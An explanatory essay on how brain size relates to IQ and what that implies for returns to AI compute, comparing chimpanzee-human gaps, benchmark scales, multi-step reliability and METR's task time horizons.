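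The first study to use MRI scans, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 between brain size and IQ among 20 men, and most later results were much lower. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 194 samples with more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.23, or 0.24 among healthy people. Three earlier meta-analyses had found 0.33, 0.24 and 0.31. To see why these figures vary, Pietschnig and colleagues repeated the calculation in 432 reasonable ways, changing which samples they included and how they combined them. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters were no higher than 0.26. Selective publication seems to have inflated the correlation somewhat. Poor IQ tests may have lowered it, since samples of healthy people gave 0.31 with the best tests and 0.19 with tests rated one grade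 lower.

In *Are bigger brains smarter?*, Nave, Jung and colleagues avoided the problem of selective publication by publishing their plan in advance and then analysing one large sample, 13,608 adults from the British health study UK Biobank. They found a correlation of 0.19 between brain size and intelligence after adjusting for sex, age, height and ancestry. Without the adjustment for height, the correlation was 0.21, so height explains little of it.

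The test Nave and colleagues used had 13 questions and lasted two minutes. When people took it more than once, their scores correlated at only 0.60 to 0.69, and this much noise lowers the measured correlation with brain size. Their manuscript divides the measured correlation of 0.19 by 0.60 to get a corrected value of 0.32. The usual correction divides by the square root of 0.60, which gives about 0.25. Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, later used four tests on a larger group from the same study and estimated 0.28.

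The true correlation is therefore probably about 0.25. Squaring it gives the share of variation in IQ that brain size can account for, about 6 percent. Even if brain size causes the whole correlation, giving everyone a brain of the same size would reduce the standard deviation of IQ only from 15 points to about 14.5.

### Comparing siblings

People with larger brains might score higher for reasons other than brain size. Yudkowsky warns of "reams of probable confounders", such as childhood nutrition. Gideon Nave gives another example in the Association for Psychological Science's *Bigger Brains Linked With Slightly Better Cognitive Performance*. If people with larger brains were better parents, their children would inherit large brains and also do well on tests because of their upbringing.

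Siblings have the same parents and usually grow up in the same home, so these explanations can't easily account for a sibling with a larger brain scoring higher. Comparing siblings also removes any correlation between brain size and IQ that comes only from marriage patterns. If people with high IQs have tended to marry people with large brains, then after some generations the same families would carry genes for both, even if brain size had no effect on IQ. But each parent has two copies of each gene and passes on one of them at random, so a child who gets the copy for a larger brain is no more likely than a sibling to get the copy for a higher IQ elsewhere in the genome.

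The correlation between brain size and intelligence persists within families. Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019), in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, found a within-family correlation of 0.18 in a sample of 1,022 people. In another sample of 2,698 people, they used head circumference as the measure of size and found a correlation of 0.19. Earlier sibling studies had found no correlation, but each had fewer than 100 people.

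Something that affects only one sibling, such as an illness, could still change both brain size and IQ. Genetic evidence helps rule this out. If a larger brain raises IQ, gene variants that enlarge the brain should also raise IQ, but many variants could raise IQ without enlarging the brain. Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2020), in *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci*, searched the genome for variants linked to brain volume. Lee and Morris (2025) report that the 24 strongest all affected IQ in the same direction as brain volume. Of the 243 variants most strongly linked to IQ, only 62 percent affected brain volume in the same direction as IQ.

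Lee and Morris conclude that the link is "probably causal", but add that the pattern weakens in larger genetic studies. They suspect brain volume is a proxy for something else, possibly the number of neurons in certain regions. Nobody seems to have tested whether people with higher IQs have more neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* suggests this may be because counting neurons involves dissolving the brain.

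### Extending the line to larger brains

Ryan Greenblatt used the correlation in June 2025 to estimate what a much larger brain would add, in a footnote to Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*. He took one SD of brain size to be a 12 percent increase in volume, and the correlation with IQ to be 0.3. If every 12 percent increase adds the same amount,

SDs of brain size = log(size ratio) / log(1.12)

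gain in IQ, in SDs = correlation × SDs of brain size

A brain ten times larger would be about 20 SDs larger on a log scale (log(10) / log(1.12) = 1 / 0.0492), which gives a gain of about 6 SDs of IQ. The table gives results for other sizes and for a correlation of 0.2, which is closer to what Lee and colleagues found among siblings.

| Brain size | SDs of brain size | IQ gain if the correlation is 0.3 | IQ gain if the correlation is 0.2 |
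|---|---|---|---|
| 12 percent larger | 1 | 0.3 SDs (4.5 points) | 0.2 SDs (3 points) |
| 2 times larger | 6.1 | 1.8 SDs (28 points) | 1.2 SDs (18 points) |
| 3.5 times larger | 11.1 | 3.3 SDs (50 points) | 2.2 SDs (33 points) |
| 10 times larger | 20.3 | 6.1 SDs (91 points) | 4.1 SDs (61 points) |

Human brains are about 3.5 times the size of chimpanzee brains. Applied to a decrease in brain size, the third row implies that an otherwise normal person with a chimpanzee-sized brain would have an IQ of about 50 to 67. People with IQs in that range can usually hold a conversation, which no chimpanzee can do. On this estimate, brain size accounts for a good part of the difference between chimpanzees and humans, but not all of it.

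The last row is 6.1 SDs above average, a level that only about one person in two billion would reach if IQ followed a normal distribution that far.

An SD of 12 percent may be too high. Brain volume averaged 1,170 millilitres in Cox and colleagues' sample, with an SD of 111, or 9.5 percent. Goriely (2024) cites autopsies of 2,773 men whose brains averaged 1,390 grams, with an SD of 120, or 8.6 percent. A smaller SD makes the estimated gain larger, because a tenfold increase covers more SDs. With an SD of 9.5 percent, a brain ten times larger than average would be 25 SDs above average. The gain would be 7.6 SDs of IQ if the correlation is 0.3, or 5.1 if it is 0.2.

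### Greenblatt's corrections

Greenblatt wanted to know the gain from ten times more training compute, and he began by treating compute as proportional to brain size. Most of his corrections reduce the estimate of 6 SDs:

- **Data.** When developers make a model ten times larger, the most efficient approach is to train it on about ten times as much data, which takes 100 times as much compute. If a brain ten times larger is equivalent to that, ten times more compute adds only 3 SDs.
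- **Synapses.** Larger brains may have more synapses (connections) per neuron, because each neuron has more others to connect to. If the number of synapses rises with the square of brain size, the gain is again 3 SDs for ten times more compute. For a case halfway between this and simple proportion, Greenblatt gives 5 SDs, although the formula above gives about 4.
- **Running costs.** A brain ten times larger does ten times as much computation whenever it thinks. Ten times more training compute makes an AI model only about three times as expensive to run, so Greenblatt lowers his estimate to 4 or 5 SDs.
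- **Age and genes.** Ageing shrinks the brain and also lowers IQ in other ways, and harmful mutations may do the same. Part of the correlation would then have nothing to do with size.

One correction goes in the opposite direction, because a person with a larger brain doesn't get more experience to learn from, whereas developers can train a larger model on more data.

He ends up with a range of 2 to 6 SDs for each tenfold increase in training compute. He doesn't give this much weight, and relies more on evidence from AI systems, which suggests a smaller gain.

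### Two problems with the extrapolation

Comparing men and women tests the formula. Men's brains are larger by about 1.41 SDs on average, according to Cox and colleagues, so a correlation of 0.3 implies that men should score about 6 IQ points higher than women. Even a correlation of 0.2 implies 4 points. But there is little or no difference in average intelligence, although brain size predicts IQ equally well within each sex, with a correlation of 0.26 for both in Pietschnig and colleagues' healthy samples.

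Women's brains may make up for their smaller size in other ways. Nave mentions studies in which women had a thicker cortex on average, and the review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* suggests that several features of structure and connectivity compensate. If so, the gain from a larger brain depends on what else changes with it. This is a serious problem for the extrapolation, because nobody could make a human brain ten times larger without changing anything else.

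The other problem is that the extrapolation extends far beyond the data. By Goriely's figures, nearly all men's brains are within three SDs of the average, between about 1,030 and 1,750 grams. The largest of these is only 1.7 times the smallest, while the extrapolation goes up to ten times the average. Nave and colleagues also found that the link seemed weaker or absent at the extremes of brain size. That might mean returns diminish, but few people are at the extremes, and some of them may have medical conditions that affect both brain size and IQ.

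People's brain sizes vary too little for the correlation with IQ to show whether returns to brain size are logarithmic. Greenblatt's calculation assumes that they are, with every 12 percent increase in size adding the same amount to IQ. If every additional gram added the same amount instead, the result for a brain 24 percent larger than average would differ by less than half an IQ point. For a brain ten times larger, the gain would be 22.5 SDs instead of 6.1.

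### The puzzle of individual differences

Beren (2022), in *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, points out that people's abilities differ far more than scaling laws would suggest. Under OpenAI's law for model size, 12 percent more parameters would reduce a language model's loss by less than 1 percent. If brains followed a similar law, people would all be about equally capable, because human brains vary in size by less than a factor of two. Beren argues that people with IQs three standard deviations above average are responsible for most intellectual advances, while people three standard deviations below average struggle with simple intellectual tasks. Goriely gives the example of the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss. His brain weighed 1,492 grams, and about one man in five has a heavier one.

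The low correlation between brain size and IQ shows that people differ in IQ mostly for reasons other than brain size. Large differences in ability are therefore not evidence against slow returns to size, but they do show how much the other reasons matter. By the formula above, a person of average IQ would need a brain 3.1 times larger to reach an IQ of 145 if the correlation is 0.3, and 5.5 times larger if it is 0.2, yet some people reach 145 with brains of ordinary size.

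One of the explanations Beren considers is that IQ tests magnify small differences. Test makers set the SD at 15 points, so it would be 15 even if people were ten times more alike than they are. They also leave out the many questions that everyone or no one could answer. Beren thinks this is only part of the answer, because whether someone can invent new technology is a real difference outside any test. A small improvement in underlying ability might also let someone solve many more problems, if a large number of them are just out of reach for most people.

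Motivation could produce large differences between people with similar brains. A child who enjoys mathematics may think about it in every spare moment, and so get far more practice than a classmate who finds it dull. Such differences in practice probably explain a lot about who becomes a mathematician, but they explain less about IQ, because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, including kinds they have never practised.

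Brains of the same size might also be wired differently. Beren doubts that people differ in the overall layout of their brains, because brain scans would probably have revealed it, but finer patterns of connection would be harder to see. Cox and colleagues looked for such effects by combining several measures of the brain's grey matter (mostly the bodies of neurons) and white matter (the fibres that connect them). These accounted for 13.6 percent of the variation in general intelligence among older people, but only 5.4 percent among the middle-aged, no more than size alone did in the whole sample. The measures may therefore reflect damage from ageing more than lifelong differences in wiring. Wiring could still matter a great deal, since MRI scans can't show individual synapses.

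Beren favours the idea that everyone carries many slightly harmful mutations, and that people with fewer of them have higher IQs. He suggests that these mutations add noise to the brain's signals, which would most harm reasoning that takes many steps. For example, someone who gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a 20-step argument without error 82 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, the figure drops to 36 percent. A small difference in reliability can therefore make a large difference in what a person can work out. Noise would also explain why people with higher IQs tend to react faster, because people with clearer signals need less time to be sure of what they have seen.

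The genetic evidence fits this explanation but doesn't rule out the other. Lee and Morris report that the variants most strongly linked to IQ tend to affect how the nervous system develops and how synapses work, which we would expect if either noise or wiring were important. The two explanations also overlap, since a mutation could cause harm by disrupting the wiring.

If Beren is right about mutations, a person with no harmful ones could be far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived, without a larger brain. Once there were no more mutations to remove, any further improvement would have to come from greater size or a better design. Estimates of the compute needed for human-level AI that are based on the brain's size would also be too high, because a brain of that size without harmful mutations would outperform every real person.

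## Can compute and brain size be put on one scale?

Researchers measure a language model's training compute in operations and a brain's size in grams or neurons, so comparing the two requires deciding what a larger brain corresponds to in an AI model. Greenblatt's figure of 2 to 6 SDs per tenfold increase in compute depended on such a decision, and so does any attempt to test whether the AI pattern holds for chimpanzees.

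### Size, speed and learning

The most direct match is between synapses and parameters, because learning changes both. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) estimates that each pyramidal neuron, the main type in the cortex, has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses. It uses the low figure because other neurons probably have fewer. At 1,000 synapses each, the 16 billion neurons in the human cortex have about 16 trillion synapses. Other estimates for the whole brain are around 200 trillion.

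That uncertainty matters a lot for estimating how large a model must be to equal a brain, but much less for comparing people with chimpanzees. If neurons have the same number of synapses in both species, people have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzees whether the number per neuron is 1,000 or 10,000. The ratio would be higher if chimpanzees have fewer synapses per neuron in the neocortex, as Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says they seem to.

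A brain's size could instead correspond to compute per second, the speed at which a computer performs operations. A report from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy used the brain to estimate what speed would be enough for any cognitive task people can do. It compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you know is made of steel. You can work out how many bricks would replace the steel, but a better design might need fewer.

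Compute per second corresponds to running a model rather than training it. A brain with three times as many synapses, firing at the same rate as those in the smaller brain, does three times as much computation each second, so the ratio between people and chimpanzees is again about three.

Training compute also depends on how long learning lasts. A brain that is three times larger and learns for twice as long does six times as much computation while it learns.

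### Why ten times larger can mean a hundred times more compute

A model ten times larger takes ten times as much training compute if it reads the same text, but a hundred times as much if the text also grows tenfold. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers get the best results by increasing parameters and text at about the same rate. (The exponents in their fitted formula imply about 160 times as much compute.)

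Tom Davidson applies this rule to apes in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, an essay on how quickly AI might reach and pass human ability. People have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzees, and making a model three times larger would take about ten times as much training compute. He points out that the match isn't exact, because the larger model would also get three times as much data, whereas people spend only one to two times as long learning as chimpanzees do. He therefore thinks AI might gain more from a threefold increase in size than our ancestors did.

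Evolution also need not have followed the developers' rule. Training compute depends on model size multiplied by data, whereas a larger brain requires more food and a longer childhood delays reproduction, so the best balance for an animal could be quite different. The rule gives the compute needed to make a model three times larger, but human learning may have increased by a different amount.

A ratio of ten can also come from multiplying the changes that did happen. The human brain is three times larger, and it learns for perhaps twice as long because childhood is longer. A further factor of about 1.7 for better brain design brings the total to ten. Each of these numbers rests on an assumption:

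- The factor of two for learning time is generous. Age at first birth gave a ratio of only 1.4, which would lower the total to about seven.
- Nobody has measured the factor for design. If human brains learn a hundred times more efficiently than chimpanzee brains, the total is in the hundreds.
- Multiplying size by time treats them as interchangeable, so that a brain half as large could catch up by learning for twice as long.
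- An hour of experience counts the same for both species, even though people spend many of those hours learning from what others have already worked out.

| Measure | Human-to-chimpanzee ratio | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses, or compute per second | 3 | 0.48 |
| Neurons × years before adulthood | 4.3 | 0.63 |
| Compute for a model three times larger, with matching data | 9 | 0.95 |
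| Size × learning time × better design | 10 | 1.0 |

The choice of measure can double the apparent distance between chimpanzees and humans. If that distance is half an order of magnitude, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 equals more than three chimpanzee-to-human gaps. If it is a full order of magnitude, the step equals a little under two, which is less absurd but still far more than anyone noticed.

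### Estimates from AI systems

The gains also need a common unit. Greenblatt uses standard deviations (SDs) because many tests report how widely people's scores vary. He converted GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's percentiles on standard exams into SDs from the average test taker. GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 by 0.5 SDs on the SAT, 1.2 on the LSAT (the American law school admission test) and 1.9 on AP Calculus. He estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute, so the gain is around 1 SD per tenfold increase, with a wide margin of error.

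OpenAI's reasoning models give a similar figure. On AIME and on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, o1 did about 1 SD better than its early version, o1-preview, and o3 did about 1 SD better than o1. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt finds a similar ratio plausible for the earlier pair. But he is counting compute for reinforcement learning, which was then a small part of the total. Total training compute may have grown by much less than ten times, so this gain isn't strictly comparable with GPT-4's.

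AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, improved faster. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, its Elo rating (a score based on wins and losses) rose from 2,400, about the level of the thousandth-best human player, to 4,000, a little above the best. Greenblatt counts this as a gain of 1.9 SDs among Go players for 2.7 times as much compute, or more than 4 SDs per tenfold increase. He lowers the estimate to between 2 and 4, partly because progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast. He also suspects the rate would be closer to 1 SD if the program could not search through possible moves during a game.

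These SDs come from different groups. People who enter programming contests or apply to law school vary less in the relevant skills than the general population does, so one SD among them is probably a smaller difference in skill. Greenblatt accepts that mixing the groups is messy but doubts that it changes the result much compared with the other sources of error.

### Estimates from human brains

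Davidson uses a figure of about 5 IQ points for a brain 10 percent larger, slightly more than Greenblatt's. Extended to a tripling of brain size, this gives about 60 points, or 4 SDs. He counts that tripling as a tenfold increase in compute, so his rate is about 4 SDs per tenfold increase in compute.

Another approach is to ask how much compute separates an average person from a genius. In the toy model of tickybob (2025), in *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, brain volume explains 5 percent of the variation in intelligence, and the SD of cortical neuron counts is 17 percent. If neurons explained all the variation, their SD would have to be 4.47 times larger (1 / √0.05), or 76 percent. The most intelligent of ten billion people should be about 6.5 SDs above average, and so would need

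1 + 0.76 × 6.5 = 5.9

times as many neurons as the average person. A model with six times the parameters takes about 36 times the compute, or a little over 1.5 orders of magnitude. That comes to 4.2 SDs per tenfold.

Because the model adds the same number of neurons for every SD, it implies that someone 1.4 SDs below average, with an IQ of 79, would have fewer than zero neurons. If every SD instead multiplies the number of neurons by the same factor, as logarithmic returns require, the genius needs 96 times as many neurons and about 9,000 times as much compute, and the rate falls to 1.6 SDs per tenfold increase. The multiplying version seems better because it at least gives possible neuron counts for people below average.

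### A guess from test questions

Another guess, 50 IQ points per tenfold increase in effective compute, comes from comparing how sharply test questions separate people with how sharply they separate AI models. Psychologists who study IQ tests question by question use the same kind of S-shaped curve as the AI capability index. On a typical question, the chance of a correct answer rises from 10 to 90 percent over roughly 50 IQ points. AI models' scores on a benchmark typically rise from 10 to 90 percent as effective compute grows about tenfold. If the two rises represent the same gain in ability, a tenfold increase in effective compute corresponds to about 50 IQ points, or 3.3 SDs.

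The range around this guess is wide, from 25 to 100 points, because some benchmarks take only half an order of magnitude and others take two.

That range may still be too narrow, because the figure of one order of magnitude is inferred from two assumptions, that effective compute grows about tenfold a year and that a typical benchmark lasts about a year. Denain compared models on MATH Level 5 and found a gain of only 17 percentage points per tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, going from 10 to 90 percent takes nearly five orders of magnitude, each worth about 11 IQ points. The comparison between people and AI also uses single questions for people but whole benchmarks for AI. Because a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, models take longer to get through it than to master a single question.

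Giving AI models IQ tests directly suggests a lower rate than 50 points. On questions kept offline, which models were unlikely to have seen in training, the best scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by mid-2026. That is roughly 15 points a year, or 1 SD per tenfold increase in effective compute if effective compute grew tenfold each year. This estimate may be too low because AI models have uneven skills. They can master some parts of a mixed test early and others late, which spreads their progress on the whole test over a longer period.

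| Evidence | What increases tenfold | Group that defines the SD | SDs gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on exams | Effective training compute | Exam takers | About 1 |
| o1-preview to o1 to o3 | Reinforcement learning compute | Contest entrants | About 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Compute within one training run | Go players | 2 to 4 |
| Brain size and IQ (Greenblatt) | Training compute | General population | 2 to 6 |
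| Brain size and IQ (Davidson) | Training compute | General population | About 4 |
| Neuron counts and IQ (tickybob) | Training compute | General population | 4.2, or 1.6 with multiplying |
| Sharpness of test questions | Effective training compute | General population | 3.3 (1.7 to 6.7) |

Greenblatt settles on about 1.2 SDs per tenfold increase in effective compute, for the period when AI systems can do AI research without people. He assumes that some of the progress would go into running three times as many copies at 1.25 times the speed, so the gain would be a bit larger if developers put all of it into ability.

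### Applying the rates to chimpanzees

If these rates hold across species, multiplying them by the difference in resources should show how much of the gap between chimpanzees and people comes from scale. The table gives the results for the threefold difference in brain size alone and for the tenfold difference in effective training compute.

| SDs per tenfold | Threefold difference | Tenfold difference |
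|---|---|---|
| 1 (language models) | 0.5 SDs | 1 SD |
| 2 (AlphaGo Zero, low) | 1.0 SDs | 2 SDs |
| 3.3 (test questions) | 1.6 SDs | 3.3 SDs |
| 4 (AlphaGo Zero, high) | 1.9 SDs | 4 SDs |
| 6 (Greenblatt on brain size and IQ) | 2.9 SDs | – |

The last cell is empty because 6 SDs is the gain from a tenfold increase in brain size, not compute. If we assume compute grows with the square of brain size, the rate halves to 3 SDs per tenfold increase in compute. Tripling brain size then means nine times the compute, and the predicted gain is still 2.9 SDs. Applying 6 SDs to each tenfold increase in compute would wrongly double that prediction. With Davidson's steeper relation between brain size and IQ, the predicted gain from tripling brain size is 4 SDs.

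At the language models' rate, scale explains between half an SD and one SD of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. One SD separates an average person from someone who scores higher than 84 percent of the population, and the gap between humans and chimpanzees seems larger than that.

Nobody has measured the true distance in SDs. It is probably more than three, because even people with IQs around 55 can usually talk. If it were ten, to pick a number for illustration, scale would explain 5 to 10 percent of it at the rate from language models, and 29 to 40 percent at the rates from brain size and IQ. For scale to explain all of it, each tenfold increase in compute would have to add 10 SDs, or each tenfold increase in brain size would have to add 21 SDs, and all of the estimates are lower than that.

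### Where the rest could come from

The simplest explanation is that most of the difference in ability between chimpanzees and people comes from causes other than the number of neurons. The two species also differ in language, accumulated culture and perhaps how their brains learn, and a neuron count may not reflect any of these.

If the language models' rate of 1 SD per tenfold increase is right, though, better brain algorithms alone could explain 9 of the 10 SDs only if human brains learned a billion times more efficiently than chimpanzee brains. That seems implausible for a few million years of evolution, especially since the human cortex looks so much like an enlarged ape cortex. Culture is a more plausible explanation, because it lets each person learn from the experience of millions.

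Brains may also gain more from scale than current AI does, and the data on people give this some support. A brain ten times larger would add 4 to 8 SDs, depending on how steeply IQ rises with brain size. At the rate from exams, a language model ten times larger would gain only about 1 SD with the same data, or 2 with ten times the data. AlphaGo Zero's faster progress suggests that AI systems can have a steeper curve too, at least in a game with clear wins and losses. Greenblatt expects AI's returns to move closer to the brain's as AI improves, at least once it is well beyond human ability.

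Even if the whole correlation between brain size and IQ is caused by differences in brain size, the predicted difference between the species is only about 3 to 4 SDs. So if the actual gap is close to 10 SDs, this steeper curve leaves much of it unexplained.

The unit may also fail outside the human range. A commenter on tickybob's post suggests that features such as brain volume and the number of synapses per neuron might add together to produce intelligence, so that a strong feature can make up for a weak one, or they might multiply, so that one very low value can make the whole product low. The two would produce differently shaped distributions of ability, but we can't tell from IQ scores which is right, because publishers fit the scores to a bell curve either way.

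Whether each SD multiplies ability or adds to it matters little when comparing two ordinary people, but it matters a great deal over ten SDs. Suppose each SD multiplies some underlying ability by 1.5. A person one SD below average then has two thirds of the average ability, and a mind ten SDs below has less than a fiftieth. If each SD below average instead subtracts a third of the average ability, the person still has two thirds, but ability reaches zero at three SDs below, so a score ten SDs below average has no meaning.

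A single number also doesn't show how much the gap in ability depends on the task. Practised chimpanzees can match people at recalling a few flashed numerals, but chimpanzees fall far behind toddlers at social learning. Davidson warns that the comparison with chimpanzees and the correlation between brain size and IQ both treat intelligence as one-dimensional, whereas AI can be far ahead of people on one task and well behind on another. An AI model with the same average score as a person may therefore have very different abilities.

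## Do logarithmic gains on a test mean small gains in practice?

Ten times more compute adds about 9 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index, or perhaps 1 standard deviation to its score on an exam designed for people. Whether those gains are small in practice depends on what they let a model do. A model with a slightly higher score might only answer a few more questions correctly, or it might finish projects that a lower-scoring model would ruin halfway through.

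### The choice of scale

Intelligence has no natural unit. Suppose four models trained with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units of compute score 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a test, so that returns are logarithmic. A researcher could instead report ten to the power of each score, which would make measured ability proportional to compute. Another could report the logarithm of each score (0, 0.30, 0.48 and 0.60), and each tenfold increase in compute would seem to add less than the one before. All three scales rank the models in the same order.

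In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that every current measure of AI has this problem. To say that one advance was larger than another, we need a scale on which each unit means the same amount, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50 percent better. Early thermometers had a milder version of the problem, because mercury and alcohol don't expand in quite the same way. Physicists solved it by improving their theories and instruments together. Lewis is less hopeful about AI in the near future, because its measures differ much more than two thermometers do. Over the same years, progress is linear on one measure and exponential on another.

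### From scores to odds

Capability indexes and modern IQ tests get their units by assuming a logistic curve between ability and the chance of success. That assumption gives equal steps a definite meaning, in terms of odds. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50 percent chance is odds of 1 and a 90 percent chance is odds of 9. For a benchmark with slope *s*, the logistic formula becomes

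odds = e^(*s* × (ability − difficulty))

and each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds by e^*s*. If returns are logarithmic, ability equals *k* × ln(compute) plus a constant. Substituting this gives

odds = constant × compute^(*s* × *k*)

So when a model's index score rises with the logarithm of compute, its odds of success rise as a power of compute.

The power can be small. With the average *k* of 0.168 that Ho and colleagues found within model families, and a slope of 1, ten times more compute multiplies the odds by only 1.5. A million times more compute multiplies them by ten, which would raise a success rate of 0.1 percent to 1 percent. On a benchmark with a slope of 3, the same millionfold increase would multiply the odds by about 1,000 and raise the success rate from 0.1 percent to about 51 percent.

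We can convert IQ gains to odds in the same way. If the chance of answering a typical question correctly rises from 10 to 90 percent over 50 IQ points, the odds rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. One SD (15 points) then multiplies the odds by 3.7. At the language models' rate of about 1 SD per tenfold increase in compute, the odds would grow in proportion to compute to the power of 0.57.

Multiplying the odds of success by ten matters more for some tasks than for others. It raises a success rate of 0.1 percent to 1 percent, 50 percent to 91 percent, and 99 percent to 99.9 percent. Lewis suggests that even a low success rate could be transformative in science, where one breakthrough can make up for many failures. For an autopilot, almost all the value may lie in the last fraction of a percent of reliability.

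The logistic curve is still an assumption. Lewis points out that a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent fits the AI benchmark data just as well (the two fits explain 86.4 and 86.8 percent of the variation). On a straight line, equal steps in ability add equal numbers of percentage points instead of multiplying the odds. The two curves differ most at very low and very high success rates, where AI benchmarks provide the least reliable data. Chess has enough games to settle such questions, and its rating system switched to a logistic curve because weak players beat strong ones more often than the older bell-curve formula predicted.

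Even if the curve is right, it describes only the odds of answering test questions correctly. A model that beats another in 99.9 percent of programming contests has odds of winning of about 1,000 to 1, but Lewis doubts that this makes it a thousand times better at programming.

### Reliability over many steps

Long tasks are the clearest case in which small gains on a test could become large gains in practice. Suppose an agent (an AI system that works through a task by itself) gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing *n* steps is *pⁿ*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps it can complete with a success rate of *r*:

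steps = ln(*r*) / ln(*p*)

| Accuracy per step | Gain in accuracy (points) | Steps with a 50% chance of success | Steps with an 80% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | – | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 9 | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 0.09 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Each row adds a tenth as much accuracy as the one before, but the agent can complete tasks ten times as long. On a test made of single steps, progress would seem to be coming to a stop.

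When mistakes are rare, the number of steps an agent has an even chance of completing without a mistake is about 0.69 times its odds of getting a single step right. If those odds grow as a power of compute, the length of task the agent can complete grows as the same power. Each doubling of compute could therefore add only a fixed amount to an index score while multiplying task length by a fixed factor.

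Sinha and colleagues tested how well real models carry out many steps in a row. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so failures are errors in carrying out the steps.

The five largest of the seven models they compared (from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families) were almost perfect on the first step. But even the best, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted for significantly more turns, and the benefit of size did not seem to diminish, although neither family had more than four sizes. This is better evidence about scale than a comparison of different companies' models, because models within a family have much more in common.

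The models also became less accurate as they went on, which the formula doesn't allow for. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the worse the model did on turn 100. Making the models larger did not fix this. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have the problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

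In a final test, the researchers gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list each could add up with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If the simple formula held, they would make one mistake in about 9,800, 1,900 and 540 steps, respectively. Their accuracy per step would be 99.99, 99.95 and 99.81 percent, differences that would barely show up in a short test.

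### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests agents on tasks more realistic than adding numbers, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people first attempt each task, and their average time becomes its length. METR then fits a logistic curve to an agent's successes and failures to find its 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take skilled people two hours, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

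| Model | Date METR added it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 53 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week |

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the measurements and added tasks far longer than any in the original set. The doubling time is now about 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

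The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because few of METR's tasks at the time were long enough to challenge the model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the results, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a consistent error in those times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

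Equal ratios of task length also don't always mean equal increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Extending the length of task AI can do from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

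Lewis gives a reason to doubt that the exponential trend shows exponential growth in ability. On METR's tasks, each additional 6 percent of the tasks a model completes corresponds to about one doubling of its horizon. The same results therefore show linear growth in the share of tasks completed and exponential growth in horizon. He suggests that the horizon may grow exponentially because the time a person needs rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A times table takes a child much longer than an adult, and a doctoral exam question might take the adult weeks, but few people would say the child, the adult and a doctoral student differ in mathematical ability by many orders of magnitude.

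He also points out an odd consequence of treating the horizon as ability itself. Opus 4.6's gain over Opus 4.5 (426 minutes) would be larger than all earlier progress in AI (293 minutes). This seems a good objection to using hours as a unit of intelligence, but it is a weaker objection to using them to measure what an agent can finish, which is closer to what an employer cares about.

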